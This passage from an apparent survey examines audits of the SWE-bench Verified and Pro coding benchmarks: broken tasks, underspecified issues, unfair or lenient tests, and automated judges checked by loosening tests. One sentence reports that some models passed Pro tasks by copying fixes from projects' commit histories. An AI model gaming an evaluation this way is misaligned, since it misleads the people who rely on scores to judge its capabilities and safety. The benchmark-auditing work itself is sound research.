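Pro is therefore a favourable case for written specifications, because the people who wrote them could see both the reference fix and the tests, which someone filing an ordinary issue does not have. But its tasks also have more to specify. The reference fixes average 107.4 lines across 4.1 files, and Deng and colleagues excluded edits of ten lines or fewer.

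### The July 2026 audit

In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026), OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of Pro and estimated that about 30% of the public tasks were broken. An automated filter examined the task text, the tests and models' attempts for all 731 tasks and flagged 286. Two separate reviews then covered the flagged tasks.

In one review, OpenAI gave agents based on Codex, its coding tool, access to each task's repository and a working environment. The agents could run tests, read nearby code and study failed attempts. After the agents made several independent passes, a researcher read the summaries and made the final judgement. The review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the public set.

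For the other, five trained software engineers reviewed each task. They formed an opinion from the task text, the tests and the reference fix before looking at the filter's analysis or the models' attempts. They passed disagreements on for further review. They judged 249 tasks (34.1%) broken.

The difference may be partly due to the materials available to each review. OpenAI says that access to the repository helped the agents separate ordinary ambiguity, which nearby code can resolve, from real underspecification. It does not list the repository among the materials the engineers used to form their first opinion. If the engineers relied mostly on the text, they would have seen gaps that the project's conventions fill.

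OpenAI also reports that the engineers' judgements overlapped with 74% of the fault categories that the agent-assisted review had assigned. This figure measures agreement on the type of fault, not on whether a task is broken, although The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* presents it as agreement in 74% of cases. Both reviews covered the same 286 tasks, and given how many each found broken, they must have agreed that at least 163 were broken, which is 22.3% of the public set.

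OpenAI sorted the faults into four categories. Overly strict tests enforce details that the prompt doesn't give. Underspecified prompts omit requirements that the tests enforce and an agent could not reasonably infer. Low-coverage tests accept incomplete fixes, and misleading prompts point towards the wrong behaviour or contradict the tests.

Only low-coverage tests have a published share. They were the engineers' most common label for 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the agent-assisted review. Subtracting these from the totals leaves 24.7% and 23.3%, so most of the gap between the two reviews concerns weak tests. Since weak tests don't show that the text left the correct behaviour open, a figure of just under a quarter is more relevant here than the headline 30%. (The subtraction treats each broken task as having one main fault, although the engineers often chose several.)

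Models can also pass some of the tasks labeled "broken". The best pass rate on the public set had reached 80.3%, which leaves about 144 failures. The agent-assisted review found about 170 broken tasks even after setting aside weak tests, so the best model must have passed at least 26 of them.

A task from the Open Library project shows how added detail can cause a failure. The agent must write code that formats table-of-contents entries as text. The task text specifies the output down to individual characters, and its examples put one space before the first vertical bar, but the hidden tests require two. An agent that follows the text exactly therefore fails, so every patch in *A* lies outside *P*. With a vaguer description, the agent might have looked for the right spacing in existing code.

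The table shows how much each audit's rate depends on the tasks that the reviewers were given.

| Audit | Tasks reviewed | Judged flawed | Share of the whole benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brand and Denain, Verified | 40 of the 85 that five leading submissions all failed | 14 (35%) | 5% to 10%, by projection |
| OpenAI, February 2026, Verified | 138 that o3 did not solve consistently | 82 (59%) | 16.4%, if all the others are sound |
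| OpenAI, July 2026, Pro, agent-assisted | 286 that a filter flagged | 200 (70%) | 27.4%, if all the others are sound |
| OpenAI, July 2026, Pro, engineers | The same 286 | 249 (87%) | 34.1%, if all the others are sound |

The July filter selected tasks that showed signs of faults, not just tasks that models failed, so high fault rates among the flagged tasks are unsurprising. OpenAI does not report checking any of the 445 tasks that the filter did not flag. It says that "not broken" was never the engineers' most common label for any flagged task, yet it counts only 249 of the 286 as broken. Perhaps the engineers considered the faults in the other 37 minor, but OpenAI doesn't explain the difference.

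With weak tests set aside, the higher rate for Pro (23% to 25%, against 16.4% for Verified) doesn't show that written requirements make matters worse, because Pro's tasks are larger and the two reviews covered different kinds of samples. The July filter covered Pro's entire public set, whereas the February audit looked only at tasks that o3 failed. Without the added text, Pro might have had many more unfair tasks. The Pro results do show that people who could see the answer and were trying to write down everything the tests required often failed.

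### One mismatch with two names

According to two footnotes in the July post, "overly strict tests" is a new name for narrow tests, and "underspecified prompts" is a new name for wide tests. OpenAI therefore blamed the tests in tasks like sympy-18199 in February, but blamed the prompts for the same kind of mismatch in July.

Sympy-18199 can fairly be described as having either an underspecified prompt or wide tests, because one could repair it by adding the two missing issues to its text or by removing the tests for them. But a reader who compares a count of "underspecified prompts" with a count of "wide tests" might think that the counts measure different problems.

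The definitions also differ slightly. Under the February definition, a test is wide if it checks something that the description doesn't specify, while under the July definition, a prompt is underspecified only if it omits something that is "not reasonably inferable". Brand and Denain's task about negative hours and minutes fits the February definition but perhaps not the July one.

With narrow tests, too, either the test or the issue text can be blamed. OpenAI faults the pylint test for requiring `get_annotation`, but under Pro's design the missing name would count as a gap in the text and be added. The name of an internal function doesn't matter to the user who wanted type hints in a diagram, though, while support for composite moduli changes what `nthroot_mod` can do for its users.

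Wide tests are therefore better evidence than narrow ones that an issue description omits behaviour people want. The February audit found wide tests in 26 tasks, or 5.2% of Verified. The distinction is only a rough guide, because some narrow tests check details that users can see and some wide tests result from errors in assembling the benchmark.

### OpenAI's interest and the outside checks

OpenAI sells models that compete on these benchmarks, so it benefits when people attribute failures to the tasks. In February, The Decoder raised another possible motive, which is that a benchmark models have memorised can make rivals look better than they are. By July, OpenAI also had a reason to dislike Pro. The Decoder reports that Codex with GPT-5.5 scored 31 on Pro and between 64 and 84 on other tests. In mid-June, the analytics firm Artificial Analysis replaced Pro in its coding index with another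 benchmark, DeepSWE, because some models had copied fixes from projects' commit histories. Codex's index score then rose from 65 to 76, passing Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.8, at 73.

There are still reasons to take the audits seriously. OpenAI had created Verified and recommended Pro, so each audit meant admitting a mistake. It also uses such scores when deciding whether a model is safe to release, so a benchmark that understates a model's abilities could mislead it. Above all, others have found similar faults.

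*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, published on the forum LessWrong a day after the February post, audited 100 randomly chosen Pro tasks, relying at least partly on Anthropic's Claude. The most common fault in the tests was leniency. In a task from the forum software NodeBB, users should be able to register with an invitation and no email address, but both tests supply an email address, so neither checks this. The random sample helps explain why the audit found so much leniency, since a sample of tasks that models fail would mostly miss it.

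The same post describes a task from the software project flipt whose tests require a wrong answer. The `isnotoneof` operator should return true when a value is absent from a list. The test checks the number 3 against a list that doesn't contain it and requires false, because the original developer made a mistake that the project corrected later. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* also criticizes "requirements inflation", in which the added requirements include implementation details that no test checks. A forum commenter who reported auditing the whole public set estimated that 15% to 24% of the tasks are unsolvable because of ambiguity or narrow tests. The top of that range is close to OpenAI's figures when weak tests are excluded, though a forum comment is not strong evidence.

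Datacurve, which has an interest of its own because it makes DeepSWE, examined solutions instead of tasks. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports that Datacurve found Pro's tests rejected correct solutions 24% of the time and accepted wrong ones 8.5% of the time. In one case, an agent solved the problem without a separate helper function but failed because the tests tried to import the original developer's helper. This is the same fault as in the pylint example, even though Pro has interface notes to prevent it.

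*Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) describes SWE-Bench Pro Verified, a later revision of the benchmark based on publicly reported faults. The revision gathers 119 reported tasks from the same 731 and changes 102 of them. For 75 tasks (10.3% of the public set), the reason was a narrow test that enforced details such as strings, orderings or behaviour at boundary values. This count is probably low, because public reports are unlikely to cover every fault.

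Neither of OpenAI's posts lists the tasks it counts as flawed, so readers cannot compare its verdicts with these other audits task by task. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) argues that every leaderboard should publish an audit trail that includes the hidden requirements in its tests and a second score on any cleaner subset. A list of those requirements for the 82 flawed tasks in Verified would let readers check which requirements a developer could have found in the repository.

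## What project records show was missing from the issue

Project records already contain much of the material for a list of what an issue left out. While contributors work on a fix, they ask the reporter questions, change their minds about the right behaviour and note which other problems the change solves. In open-source projects, most of these discussions stay public. They show what people in the project found missing, so a list based on them depends less on a reviewer's judgement of what a reasonable developer would infer.

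Wang, Xu and He (2026), in *PAIChecker*, studied the project records for all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. For each task they gathered the issue and its discussion, the pull request's description, review comments and commits, and any links to other issues and pull requests. They found mismatches between the issue and the pull request in 68 tasks (13.6%). This count covers the whole benchmark, whereas Brand and Denain projected from a sample of failures. A second author reviewed the draft classification and a third helped settle disagreements, but the paper gives no measure of how consistently two people would label these 500 tasks.

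### Missing requirements and defective fixes

Wang and colleagues sorted the mismatches into five patterns. They then applied the same scheme to two other datasets, SWE-Gym (2,438 Python tasks) and SWE-bench Multilingual (300 tasks in other languages).

| Pattern | What the records show | Verified | SWE-Gym | Multilingual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope creep | The pull request does more than the issue asks | 22 (4.4%) | 17.6% | 11.0% |
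| Incomplete specification | Later discussion adds to the issue or changes it | 18 (3.6%) | 14.0% | 4.3% |
| Unspecified literal | The test requires exact text that the issue does not give | 1 (0.2%) | 15.9% | 3.0% |
| Defective pull request | The fix was incomplete or caused new bugs | 30 (6.0%) | 6.2% | 8.0% |
| Follow-up pull request | The fix completes or repairs an earlier one | 3 (0.6%) | 4.5% | 0.7% |

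Only the first three patterns concern requirements missing from the issue. The counts for Verified add up to 74 because some tasks show more than one pattern. At most 33 of the 68 tasks have a defective or follow-up pull request, so at least 35 have a missing requirement, and at most 41 do. That is 7.0% to 8.2% of the benchmark, or a little more than half the headline figure.

The most common pattern, the defective pull request, is weak evidence about the issue text, because an issue can describe the right behaviour clearly and still receive a faulty fix. In sympy-13852, for example, the pull request fixed the reported problem but also caused random test failures that needed a later repair. A task based on a defective pull request may be unfair if its tests treat a bug as correct, but a clearer issue would not have helped. In a follow-up task, the repository already contains part of the solution,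 which probably makes the agent's work easier.

Sympy-18199, where the tests cover three issues but the agent sees only one, is a case of scope creep. Wang and colleagues' example is sphinx-10614. Its pull request closes three separate issues, but the task text contains only the first, number 10570. An agent could fix that issue correctly and still fail because it didn't address the other two. In 12 of the 22 tasks with scope creep, the pull request resolves several issues but the agent sees only one. In six more, it includes extra changes for other issues. In the remaining four, it adds features or fixes bugs that the issue doesn't mention.

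These 22 tasks come from the whole benchmark, but OpenAI found 26 tasks with wide tests among the 138 it audited, so at least four of OpenAI's tasks must be missing from Wang and colleagues' list of scope creep. One likely reason is that Wang and colleagues start from what contributors wrote about a pull request and then check the code. Contributors may not have mentioned extra work when a test covers an unmentioned edge case of the same bug, like the one for negative minutes. The list may also include tasks without wide tests, since a pull request can include extra work that no test checks.

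### When a maintainer had to ask

For incomplete specification, Wang and colleagues set a stricter standard than OpenAI's annotators had used. They start from the usual contents of a bug report, which are code that reproduces the problem, the actual behaviour and the expected behaviour. They call an issue incomplete only if a maintainer explicitly asked the reporter for one of these. They also include issues whose requirement changed during the discussion with the maintainers' agreement. Only 18 tasks meet this standard, 12 because the reporter supplied further details and six because the discussion led to a new problem or requirement. (The resulting 3.6% happens to equal the share of SWE-bench tasks whose text all three of OpenAI's annotators flagged, but Verified excludes those tasks.)

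In sympy-20916, the issue describes incorrect formatting and shows the expected output. A maintainer asked for more detail, and the reporter posted code with key information missing from the original description. The agent never sees this code because it is in the discussion, which the task text doesn't include.

A maintainer may ask a question even when the correct behaviour is clear. For example, code that reproduces a bug helps a developer find the cause, but the developer may already know what the output should be. In that case, the missing code makes the task harder but not ambiguous. In the six issues with a changed requirement, the original description may also be clear, so an agent has no reason to suspect that following it leads to an outdated result.

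People can apply this standard consistently. Two annotators separately labelled SWE-Gym and Multilingual, and their agreement on whether a task had any mismatch reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.91 (as with alpha, 1 is perfect agreement). OpenAI's annotators had agreed far less about the issue text. The two measures cover different questions, but annotators can more easily agree on whether a maintainer asked for an example than on whether an interpretation is "sensible".

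### What a maintainer's silence shows

Wang and colleagues argue that if a maintainer who knows the project cannot work out the requirements, a language model would probably struggle as well. This is a good reason to count the 18 tasks as underspecified, but the other 482 descriptions may still be insufficient for someone who knows less than a maintainer.

Maintainers also have reasons to stay silent about real gaps. They may remember an earlier discussion of the same problem, or they may have the authority to make the missing decision themselves. In scikit-learn-14520, for instance, the project had to decide whether to honour the `copy` parameter or retire it. The reporter could not have made that decision, and an agent has no one to consult about such a choice.

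External links raise the same difficulty. Under this standard, an issue that gives its details mainly through a link counts as complete if no developer asked for clarification. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that such a task is invalid for an agent without web access. SWE-TQ takes the opposite view of such issues.

METR's *Research Update* (2025) gives some reason to think that maintainers' extra knowledge matters less than this suggests. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, had an agent attempt real pull requests from open-source projects. Its staff read all the issues and judged that none required private knowledge, because these projects communicate publicly and their code is well structured and documented. But some public information may still be unavailable to the agent. The repository retains documentation and earlier decisions recorded in the code, while the benchmark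 leaves out the discussion of the issue itself, including any decision made there.

Silence is therefore fairly good evidence that the text was sufficient when the missing detail follows a documented convention, but poor evidence when someone still had to choose the behaviour. So 3.6% is probably too low an estimate of the share of Verified tasks with underspecified text, even though a few of the 18 tasks may lack only a convenient example.

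The same standard gives 14.0% for SWE-Gym. Wang and colleagues attribute most of the difference to the human screening of Verified. The table supports this explanation, since the patterns that an annotator could notice in the task itself are rarest in Verified. The share of defective pull requests is similar in all three datasets, but a bug discovered after the fix is much harder to spot from the task. Incomplete specification is almost as rare in Multilingual as in Verified, though, so the choice of projects probably matters too.

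Reviewers who judge the issue text and tests tend to flag different tasks from reviewers who start with the project records. Wang and colleagues also built an automated checker based on their five patterns and compared it with the labelling tool that Oliva and colleagues had developed from OpenAI's criteria. On 644 shared SWE-Gym tasks, the new checker flagged 281 and the older tool 143, with 78 in common. If the two sets of flags were unrelated, about 62 tasks would be expected in both. Each method therefore misses many problems that the other flags, although some of the difference must come from errors in the tools.

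### The wording of one exception

Wang and colleagues found only one unspecified literal in Verified, in astropy-13033, a task from an astronomy library. The issue concerns a `TimeSeries` table that lacks a required column, and its reporter asks for "an exception that tells the user which required columns are actually missing". The test checks for an exact sentence that includes "expected ['time', 'a'] as the first columns but found ['time', 'b']".

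That sentence lists the expected and actual columns, so the user has to work out the difference. An agent that instead wrote that column `a` is missing would answer the request more directly but fail the test. The issue describes the desired behaviour clearly enough, but the test is unfair because it accepts only one wording.

One such task in 500 is surprisingly few, given that OpenAI found 49 tasks with narrow tests in its February audit. Part of the gap comes from different definitions. Wang and colleagues' checker looks for a fixed value, such as a message or number, that the pull request adds and the test requires but the issue omits. OpenAI's category covers any implementation detail, including the function name in pylint-4551. Wang and colleagues do not count every naming difference as a mismatch. In dask-6862, a SWE-Gym task, they accept a different API name because the requested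 behaviour stays the same, although an agent that chose the wrong name could still fail a test.

### Mismatches among the tasks that agents fail

Wang and colleagues also compared their labels with the results of 131 agents on the Verified leaderboard. Of the 34 tasks that none of these agents resolved, 14 (41.2%) have a mismatch. The share falls steadily as the number of agents that resolved a task rises, reaching 5.7% for tasks that more than 100 agents resolved.

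The authors warn that this correlation is not causal evidence. Large changes are harder to write and more likely to resolve several issues or need a later repair, so difficulty could produce the pattern even if missing requirements had no effect. The group has only 34 tasks, and its result is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 26% to 58%. The comparison also combines all five patterns, including defective fixes.

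Of the 68 mismatched tasks, 54 were resolved by at least one agent, so a mismatch rarely makes success impossible. But when Wang and colleagues left out the 68 tasks, the agents' pass rates rose by 2.77 percentage points on average, which implies that the average agent resolved mismatched tasks about 20 percentage points less often than the others. The rankings changed for 84 of the 131 agents, though most moved by only one or two places.

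### Hidden naming contracts

A search of the code can find naming problems that Wang and colleagues' categories do not cover. Jatin Ganhotra's *Hidden naming contracts in SWE-agent benchmarks* (April 2026) is about tests that require an identifier, such as a function or class name, that appears in the reference fix but not in the issue or the original repository. *Between Spoilers and Guesswork* (2026) lists this problem among the causes of unfair failures.

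A program can apply this definition by listing the names that the reference fix introduces and the hidden tests use, then discarding every name that already appears in the issue or repository. The agent would have to guess any name that remains. This check doesn't require anyone to judge whether the issue is vague, although a person might still ask whether the project's conventions make the name predictable.

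*Between Spoilers and Guesswork* uses a related rule called DefUse, which compares the old and new versions of both the code and the tests to find newly introduced names. It keeps a name if the code defines it and the tests use it, or if the tests define it and the code uses it. The second case can occur when a test builds an input with a field that the new code must read. In an SWE-bench Pro task that adds language-setting detection to the automation tool Ansible, the rule keeps the function `get_best_parsable_locale`, which the hidden tests import from a new file.

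The table gives the results for five benchmarks. The first two consist of requests for new features.

| Benchmark | Tasks examined | Tasks with at least one DefUse name | Average number of names in those tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doc2Feat-bench | 31 | 20 (65%) | 3.2 |
| FEA-Bench | 142 | 44 (31%) | 1.8 |
| SWE-bench Pro, Python | 131 | 66 (50%) | 2.4 |
| SWE-rebench | 26 | 9 (35%) | 2.0 |
| Multi-SWE-bench, Java | 40 | 29 (73%) | 6.7 |

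The comparison includes only tasks in which two other rules had already found names to disclose, so these percentages are not rates for the full benchmarks. In another experiment, *Between Spoilers and Guesswork* uses 68 Python tasks from Pro with at least one DefUse name. If the search covered all 266 of Pro's Python tasks, about 26% have such a name, roughly half the figure in the table.

Even 26% would overstate how common hidden naming contracts are, since DefUse does not check whether the issue already gives the name. It also ignores Pro's interface notes, which are meant to supply such names. The paper's own data cast doubt on its argument that the original developer chose each selected name freely. A language model scored 160 of the names from Pro on how hard they would be to recover without the reference fix. A score of 0 means the issue states the name, 1 that the repository contains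 it, 2 that convention constrains it and 3 that the developer chose it freely. The average was 1.88, so many of the names cannot have been free choices.

The argument in the other direction is also too strong. It is reasonable for mismatched names but doesn't cover unfair tests in general. According to the paper, a test can reject a working patch only through the identifiers it refers to in that patch, so disclosing those names removes every false failure of this kind. But the test in astropy-13033 rejects reasonable patches because of the wording of a sentence, whatever their functions are called.

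A search for new names will also miss choices about existing parts of a program, such as the `copy` parameter in scikit-learn-14520. In sympy-18199, a test for composite moduli can call the existing function `nthroot_mod`, so the search finds no new name even though the agent never received the request to handle composite moduli.

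## Automated judges checked by relaxing the tests

Someone has to compare a test with the issue to notice that the test requires support for composite moduli or one particular sentence. Paying experts to do this for a whole benchmark is expensive. Language models are cheaper, but their verdicts also need checking. In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Avi Aggarwal and Yiran Hu had two models judge every task in SWE-bench Verified and the public part of SWE-bench Pro. For Verified, they then loosened the tests that both models had called unfair and reran old patches that had failed them. If many of those patches now pass, the disputed details had made them fail.

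### What the judges have to decide

The two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, receive the same instructions. They must imagine competent developers who work in the repository and have read the task text, but have not seen the tests or the original fix. The models then judge whether every correct fix written by these developers would pass the evaluation tests. In terms of the sets defined earlier, they judge whether all of *A* lies in *P*, ignoring the regression tests.

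The instructions also require a reasonable fix to handle closely related inputs as well as the reported case. This settles some disputes that depended on a reviewer's taste. In Brand and Denain's borderline task, the issue mentions negative hours, but the tests also cover negative minutes. A patch for hours alone would probably not count as a reasonable fix, so the tests would be fair.

| Score | Meaning | Example of what the tests check |
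|---|---|---|
| 1 | The text specifies the tested behaviour directly | The reporter's own failing input |
| 2 | A careful reader would infer the rest | A standard exception type, or the same function on related inputs |
| 3 | The tests accept only one of several valid visible results | An exact message or a particular order |
| 4 | The tests depend on how the developer wrote the fix | A private function, or a new name that the text never mentions |

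Scores 3 and 4 mean the task has an overspecified test. Each model lists everything the evaluation tests require and marks each item as settled by the text, settled by convention, or open. For each open item, it tries to describe a reasonable fix that would fail. One item with such a fix is enough for a 3 or 4, even if most developers would choose what the test expects. A high score therefore means only that a reasonable patch could fail, and an agent's patch may still be likely to pass.

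Two Django tasks illustrate what the judges are meant to detect. In django-16667, a user reported that `SelectDateWidget`, a form field for choosing a date, crashed with an `OverflowError` when a request contained a very large year, month or day. The test requires the widget to return the string `"0-0-0"` for such input, although the issue doesn't specify a return value. The widget already returns the submitted values for other invalid dates, so a developer who followed this precedent would fix the crash but fail the test.

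The issue in django-13794 is that the template filter `add` returned an empty string when joining a string and a lazy string (text that Django produces only when needed). A developer could fix this inside the filter, but one evaluation test adds two lazy integers with `+`, without using the filter, and passes only if the developer has changed Django's lazy objects themselves. OpenAI would probably have called this test wide, because nobody asked for lazy integers to work with `+`. Aggarwal and Hu's definition of an overspecified test covers both narrow and wide tests.

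### Testing the judges on settled cases

Aggarwal and Hu measured the judges' accuracy on tasks whose tests were already known to be fair or unfair. The unfair group consisted of 112 SWE-bench tasks for which all three of OpenAI's annotators had found the issue clear but the tests unfair, and 75 Pro tasks whose tests the later revision of Pro had changed for being too narrow. The fair group consisted of 157 tasks from Verified. All three annotators had accepted their tests, and at least 90% of the 30 best leaderboard submissions had resolved each task, with patches that differed from one another.

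They wrote the instructions using 138 of these 344 tasks, then froze the wording and ran the judges once on the other 206. A task counted as flagged only if both models gave it a 3 or 4. On the 206 tasks, the judges flagged 89% of those known to be overspecified (100 of 112) and 4% of those known to be fine (4 of 94).

The judges caught 97% of the overspecified SWE-bench tasks but only 78% of the Pro ones. Aggarwal and Hu attribute the difference to Pro's longer task texts, which include many names and messages, so more of what a test checks counts as specified. The models may also have seen some of OpenAI's public annotations in training, which could have helped with the SWE-bench tasks.

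GPT-6.1 Sol alone would have flagged 18% of the fair tasks. Claude alone produced the same rates as the two models together. The models agreed less across Verified as a whole. Both flagged 117 tasks, and 87 more got a flag from only one model. If one flag had been enough, as it was for OpenAI's annotators, the judges would have found overspecified tests in 41% of Verified tasks instead of 23%.

Small changes to the procedure mattered less. When Aggarwal and Hu ran the same instructions twice on the 138 development tasks, 6 of the combined verdicts changed. Adding the reference fix to the input changed 5, although the two models then agreed more often. OpenAI's annotators had also seen the fix, but including it seems to make little difference, at least for these two models. Replacing the full instructions with a single paragraph lowered the share of overspecified tasks caught from 81% to 72%,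 mostly because GPT-6.1 Sol missed more tasks from Pro.

The error rates were measured on tasks that were clearly fair or clearly unfair. The 157 fair tasks are among the easiest in Verified, and the judges flagged only 6 of them. They flagged 111 of the other 343 tasks (32%). The prevalence estimate depends mainly on how many of those 111 flags are right, which can't be determined from the validation.

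Even the judges' apparent errors are arguable. For each of the four fair tasks they flagged in the held-out group, both models identified a specific choice that the tests require but the text leaves open, such as the order of a list after duplicates are removed. These tests may well be overspecified under a strict reading of the definition, but they seldom reject a solution in practice because nearly every leading agent made the expected choice.

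### How many tasks the judges flag

Aggarwal and Hu report that the judges flagged 117 of the 500 tasks in Verified (23%) and 258 of the 731 public tasks in Pro (35%). In Verified, 78 of the flagged tasks have a final score of 3 and 39 have a 4. In Pro, 143 have a 3 and 115 have a 4. A score of 4, which means the tests depend on how the developer wrote the fix, is therefore about twice as common in Pro (16% of tasks) as in Verified (8%). Aggarwal and Hu had no set of Pro tasks known to be fair, so they could not measure how often the judges wrongly flag a Pro task.

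If the rates of 89% and 4% held throughout Verified, missed tasks and wrong flags would roughly cancel, and the true share would also be about 23%. But the 4% comes from only 94 tasks and is compatible with a true rate of up to 10%. At 10%, the true share would be about 17%, close to the 16.4% from OpenAI's February audit.

The judges' count may also be higher than OpenAI's simply because OpenAI's engineers reviewed only 138 tasks and looked for severe faults, while the judges covered every task and needed only one reasonable patch that would fail. The 13.6% that Wang and colleagues found in project records is lower still, although it includes defective fixes.

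The flagged tasks are much harder for agents. The top 30 submissions to Verified resolved 31% of them on average, compared with 88% of the rest. The judges flagged 85% of the tasks that none of the 30 submissions resolved, and 5% of the tasks that at least 90% of the submissions resolved.

Difficulty explains part of this. The judges flagged 13% of the tasks that OpenAI's annotators expected to take less than 15 minutes, and 58% of those expected to take more than an hour. A larger change usually comes with more assertions, and one arbitrary assertion is enough for a flag. But within each band of estimated difficulty, agents resolved flagged tasks about 52 percentage points less often than unflagged ones. The flags could also reflect something else that makes a task hard, such as a poorly described bug that agents really do fail to fix, and loosening the tests is a way to check.

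### Regrading patches that had failed

Aggarwal and Hu took the patches already published for the top 30 submissions, without running any new agents, and put them through four steps.

1. They selected failed patches that passed every regression test and failed at least one evaluation test. A patch that breaks existing behaviour has a problem beyond any disputed detail. Of the 117 flagged tasks, 108 had at least one such patch, for a total of 2,186.
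2. Claude Opus 5.5 edited the tests of each task. It saw the task text, the tests, the reference fix and both judges' explanations, but none of the agents' patches. It had to keep every requirement that the text settles and could not add, rename or delete a test. It might replace an exact message with a check on the type of error, for instance. If it disagreed with the judges, it could decline to change anything.
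3. They ran the loosened tests and accepted them only if three conditions held. At least one evaluation test still had to fail on the unfixed code, the reference fix had to pass everything, and patches that had resolved the original task had to resolve it again. After a failed check, the model could try again, up to three attempts in total.
4. They reran each of the selected patches. A patch counted as newly passing only if it passed all the evaluation and regression tests, and only if they could first reproduce its failure on the original tests.

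On flagged tasks, 90% of failed patches had failed only evaluation tests, compared with 51% on tasks that neither judge flagged. So nearly half of the failed patches on unflagged tasks had also broken something that used to work.

The model produced valid loosened tests for 93 of the 108 tasks, almost always on the first attempt, and declined the other 15. Of the 2,186 failed patches, 1,331 (61%) passed after the tests were loosened. Aggarwal and Hu count all the patches from the 15 declined tasks as still failing. Without those patches, the share is 72%.

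Counting tasks instead of patches reduces the influence of tasks with many patches. At least one patch changed from failing to passing on 86 tasks, or 17% of Verified. These are the tasks where running the code gives the judges' claim some support.

More patches will pass a loosened test, whether or not the original was unfair. Aggarwal and Hu therefore repeated the procedure on 79 tasks that neither judge had flagged, with 417 suitable patches. In a "forced" version, they told the model that reviewers had found the tests fair but that it must still loosen one requirement, the one that a differently written correct fix would most likely fail to meet. In another version, which they also ran on the flagged tasks, they gave the model no findings from the judges and let it decline to loosen the tests.

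| | Flagged, with the judges' findings | Flagged, no findings | Unflagged, forced | Unflagged, no findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 108 | 108 | 79 | 79 |
| Tasks with valid loosened tests | 93 | 82 | 76 | 0 |
| Tasks the model declined | 15 | 26 | 1 | 79 |
| Failed patches that then pass | 61% | 49% | 29% | 0% |
| Tasks with at least one such patch | 86 | 68 | 19 | 0 |

The forced version is the more useful control. It shows that a model can loosen fair tests, satisfy all three checks and still let through 29% of the failed patches. Five of the 79 tasks accounted for 96 of the 120 newly passing patches. Aggarwal and Hu read two to four patches from each of the five. In four of these tasks, the patches they read fixed the reported case but missed a related one that the removed requirement had covered, so the original tests had correctly rejected them.

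The difference between 61% and 29% is therefore evidence for the judges, but resampling the tasks gives a wide 95% interval of 14 to 50 percentage points. The flagged tasks are also harder, and the model edited a median of 11 lines of their tests, compared with 5 in the forced version, but neither difference seems to explain the result. The gap remains among tasks that similar numbers of agents had resolved, and on flagged tasks, larger edits did not let more patches pass.

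The 0% in the last column is weaker evidence than it may seem, because it reflects only the model's opinion of the tests. The model changed none of them, so no patch passed. It is also one of the two judges, and the control tasks are defined as ones it had already called fair. Aggarwal and Hu acknowledge that it is partly repeating its earlier verdict. The 15 tasks whose tests it declined to change even after seeing the judges' findings are more interesting, because there it contradicted its own earlier verdict.

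### Why the extra points are an upper bound

If every newly passing patch counted as correct, each of the 30 submissions would gain between 33 and 60 tasks, with a median of 45. The two submissions tied for first with 396 resolved tasks would rise to 437 and 434, and 28 of the 30 would change rank. Under the forced control, a submission would gain only 2 to 6 tasks.

Aggarwal and Hu call these gains an upper bound because a patch may be wrong in exactly the part that the loosened test no longer checks. Three of their examples show how much this can vary:

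- In django-11790, the login form had stopped setting the `maxlength` attribute on its username field. The original test requires the widget to store the integer 255. A patch that stores the string `'255'`, as another of Django's own fields does, produces identical HTML. It is hard to see why this patch should fail.
- The issue in django-12308 asks for valid JSON in a read-only field and proposes calling the field's `prepare_value` method. The original tests also include a Python dictionary that JSON cannot represent, which must appear in its Python form. A patch that follows the proposal raises an error on this input. The reporter suggested the approach, but a maintainer could reasonably object to the error.
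- In pylint-4661, the issue asks the tool to follow a standard that places program data under `~/.local/share`. The original test requires the cache directory instead. None of the 30 submissions resolved the task, and all 30 of their patches pass once the test is looser. But the looser test accepts almost any absolute path that names pylint, including `/tmp/pylint`, which nothing in the issue supports.

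The three checks ensure that the loosened tests still detect the original bug and accept known solutions, but they don't limit how many incorrect patches also pass. Aggarwal and Hu inspected only a few examples. A blind review of a random sample of the 1,331 patches would have given a direct estimate of how many are correct.

A crude correction is to assume that loosening the tests lets wrong patches through on the flagged tasks too, at the forced rate of 29%. About half of the 61% would then remain, and the median submission would gain roughly 24 tasks instead of 45. This correction is probably too large, because most of the control tasks had no newly passing patch.

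The gains could also understate how much unfair tests lower agents' scores, because they leave out overspecified tests that the judges missed and correct patches that unfair regression tests rejected.

### Judging without the repository

The instructions describe developers who work in the repository, but the judges have no access to it. They are given only the task text and the changes to the test files, with a few surrounding lines. Their verdicts therefore depend on guesses about which choices a developer could settle by reading the existing code. Aggarwal and Hu chose this setup so that each verdict would take a single model call. The whole study, including the regrading, cost $138.

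Automated judges can err in both directions. A judge might wrongly flag the Sphinx task about "Other Parameters" as underspecified because it doesn't have the neighbouring function that settles the question. It might also accept an unfair test when the existing code makes an alternative fix more reasonable than it looks from the issue. For example, without the code that shows how `SelectDateWidget` treats other invalid dates, a judge might take `"0-0-0"` for the widget's usual marker of a bad date and accept the test.

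The judges have probably memorized parts of well-known projects such as Django from training, so they may have more information about the code than their input contains. Aggarwal and Hu did not measure how much this helps. They also did not give the judges the repository, which OpenAI gave the agents in its July audit. Doing so would have shown how many of the 117 flags depend on the judges not seeing it.

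### SPICE and the trouble with rare faults

Other automated judges imitate OpenAI's annotation form. The best known is SPICE, a labelling tool that Oliva and colleagues built. One part of SPICE reads the issue's title and description and decides whether they are clear. Another part rates the tests, with access to the reference fix and to relevant code that a coding assistant finds in the repository. Each part runs three times and takes the majority vote. Oliva and colleagues estimate that labelling 1,000 tasks with SPICE costs $5.10, compared with about $100,000 for human experts.

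*Spec-Test Coverage Gap* reports that, on 110 tasks, SPICE agreed with the majority of OpenAI's annotators 87.3% of the time on whether the issue is clear and 68.5% of the time on the tests. Most issues are clear, so a tool could score well on them by never finding fault. A majority of annotators flagged the issue text in an estimated 12% to 14% of all the tasks they rated. If the 110 tasks are typical, a tool that called every issue clear would agree with the majority 86% to 88% of the time, about as often as SPICE. One that never faulted the tests would agree 59% to 65% of the time, so SPICE's lower score on the tests may reflect more skill than its higher score on the issues.

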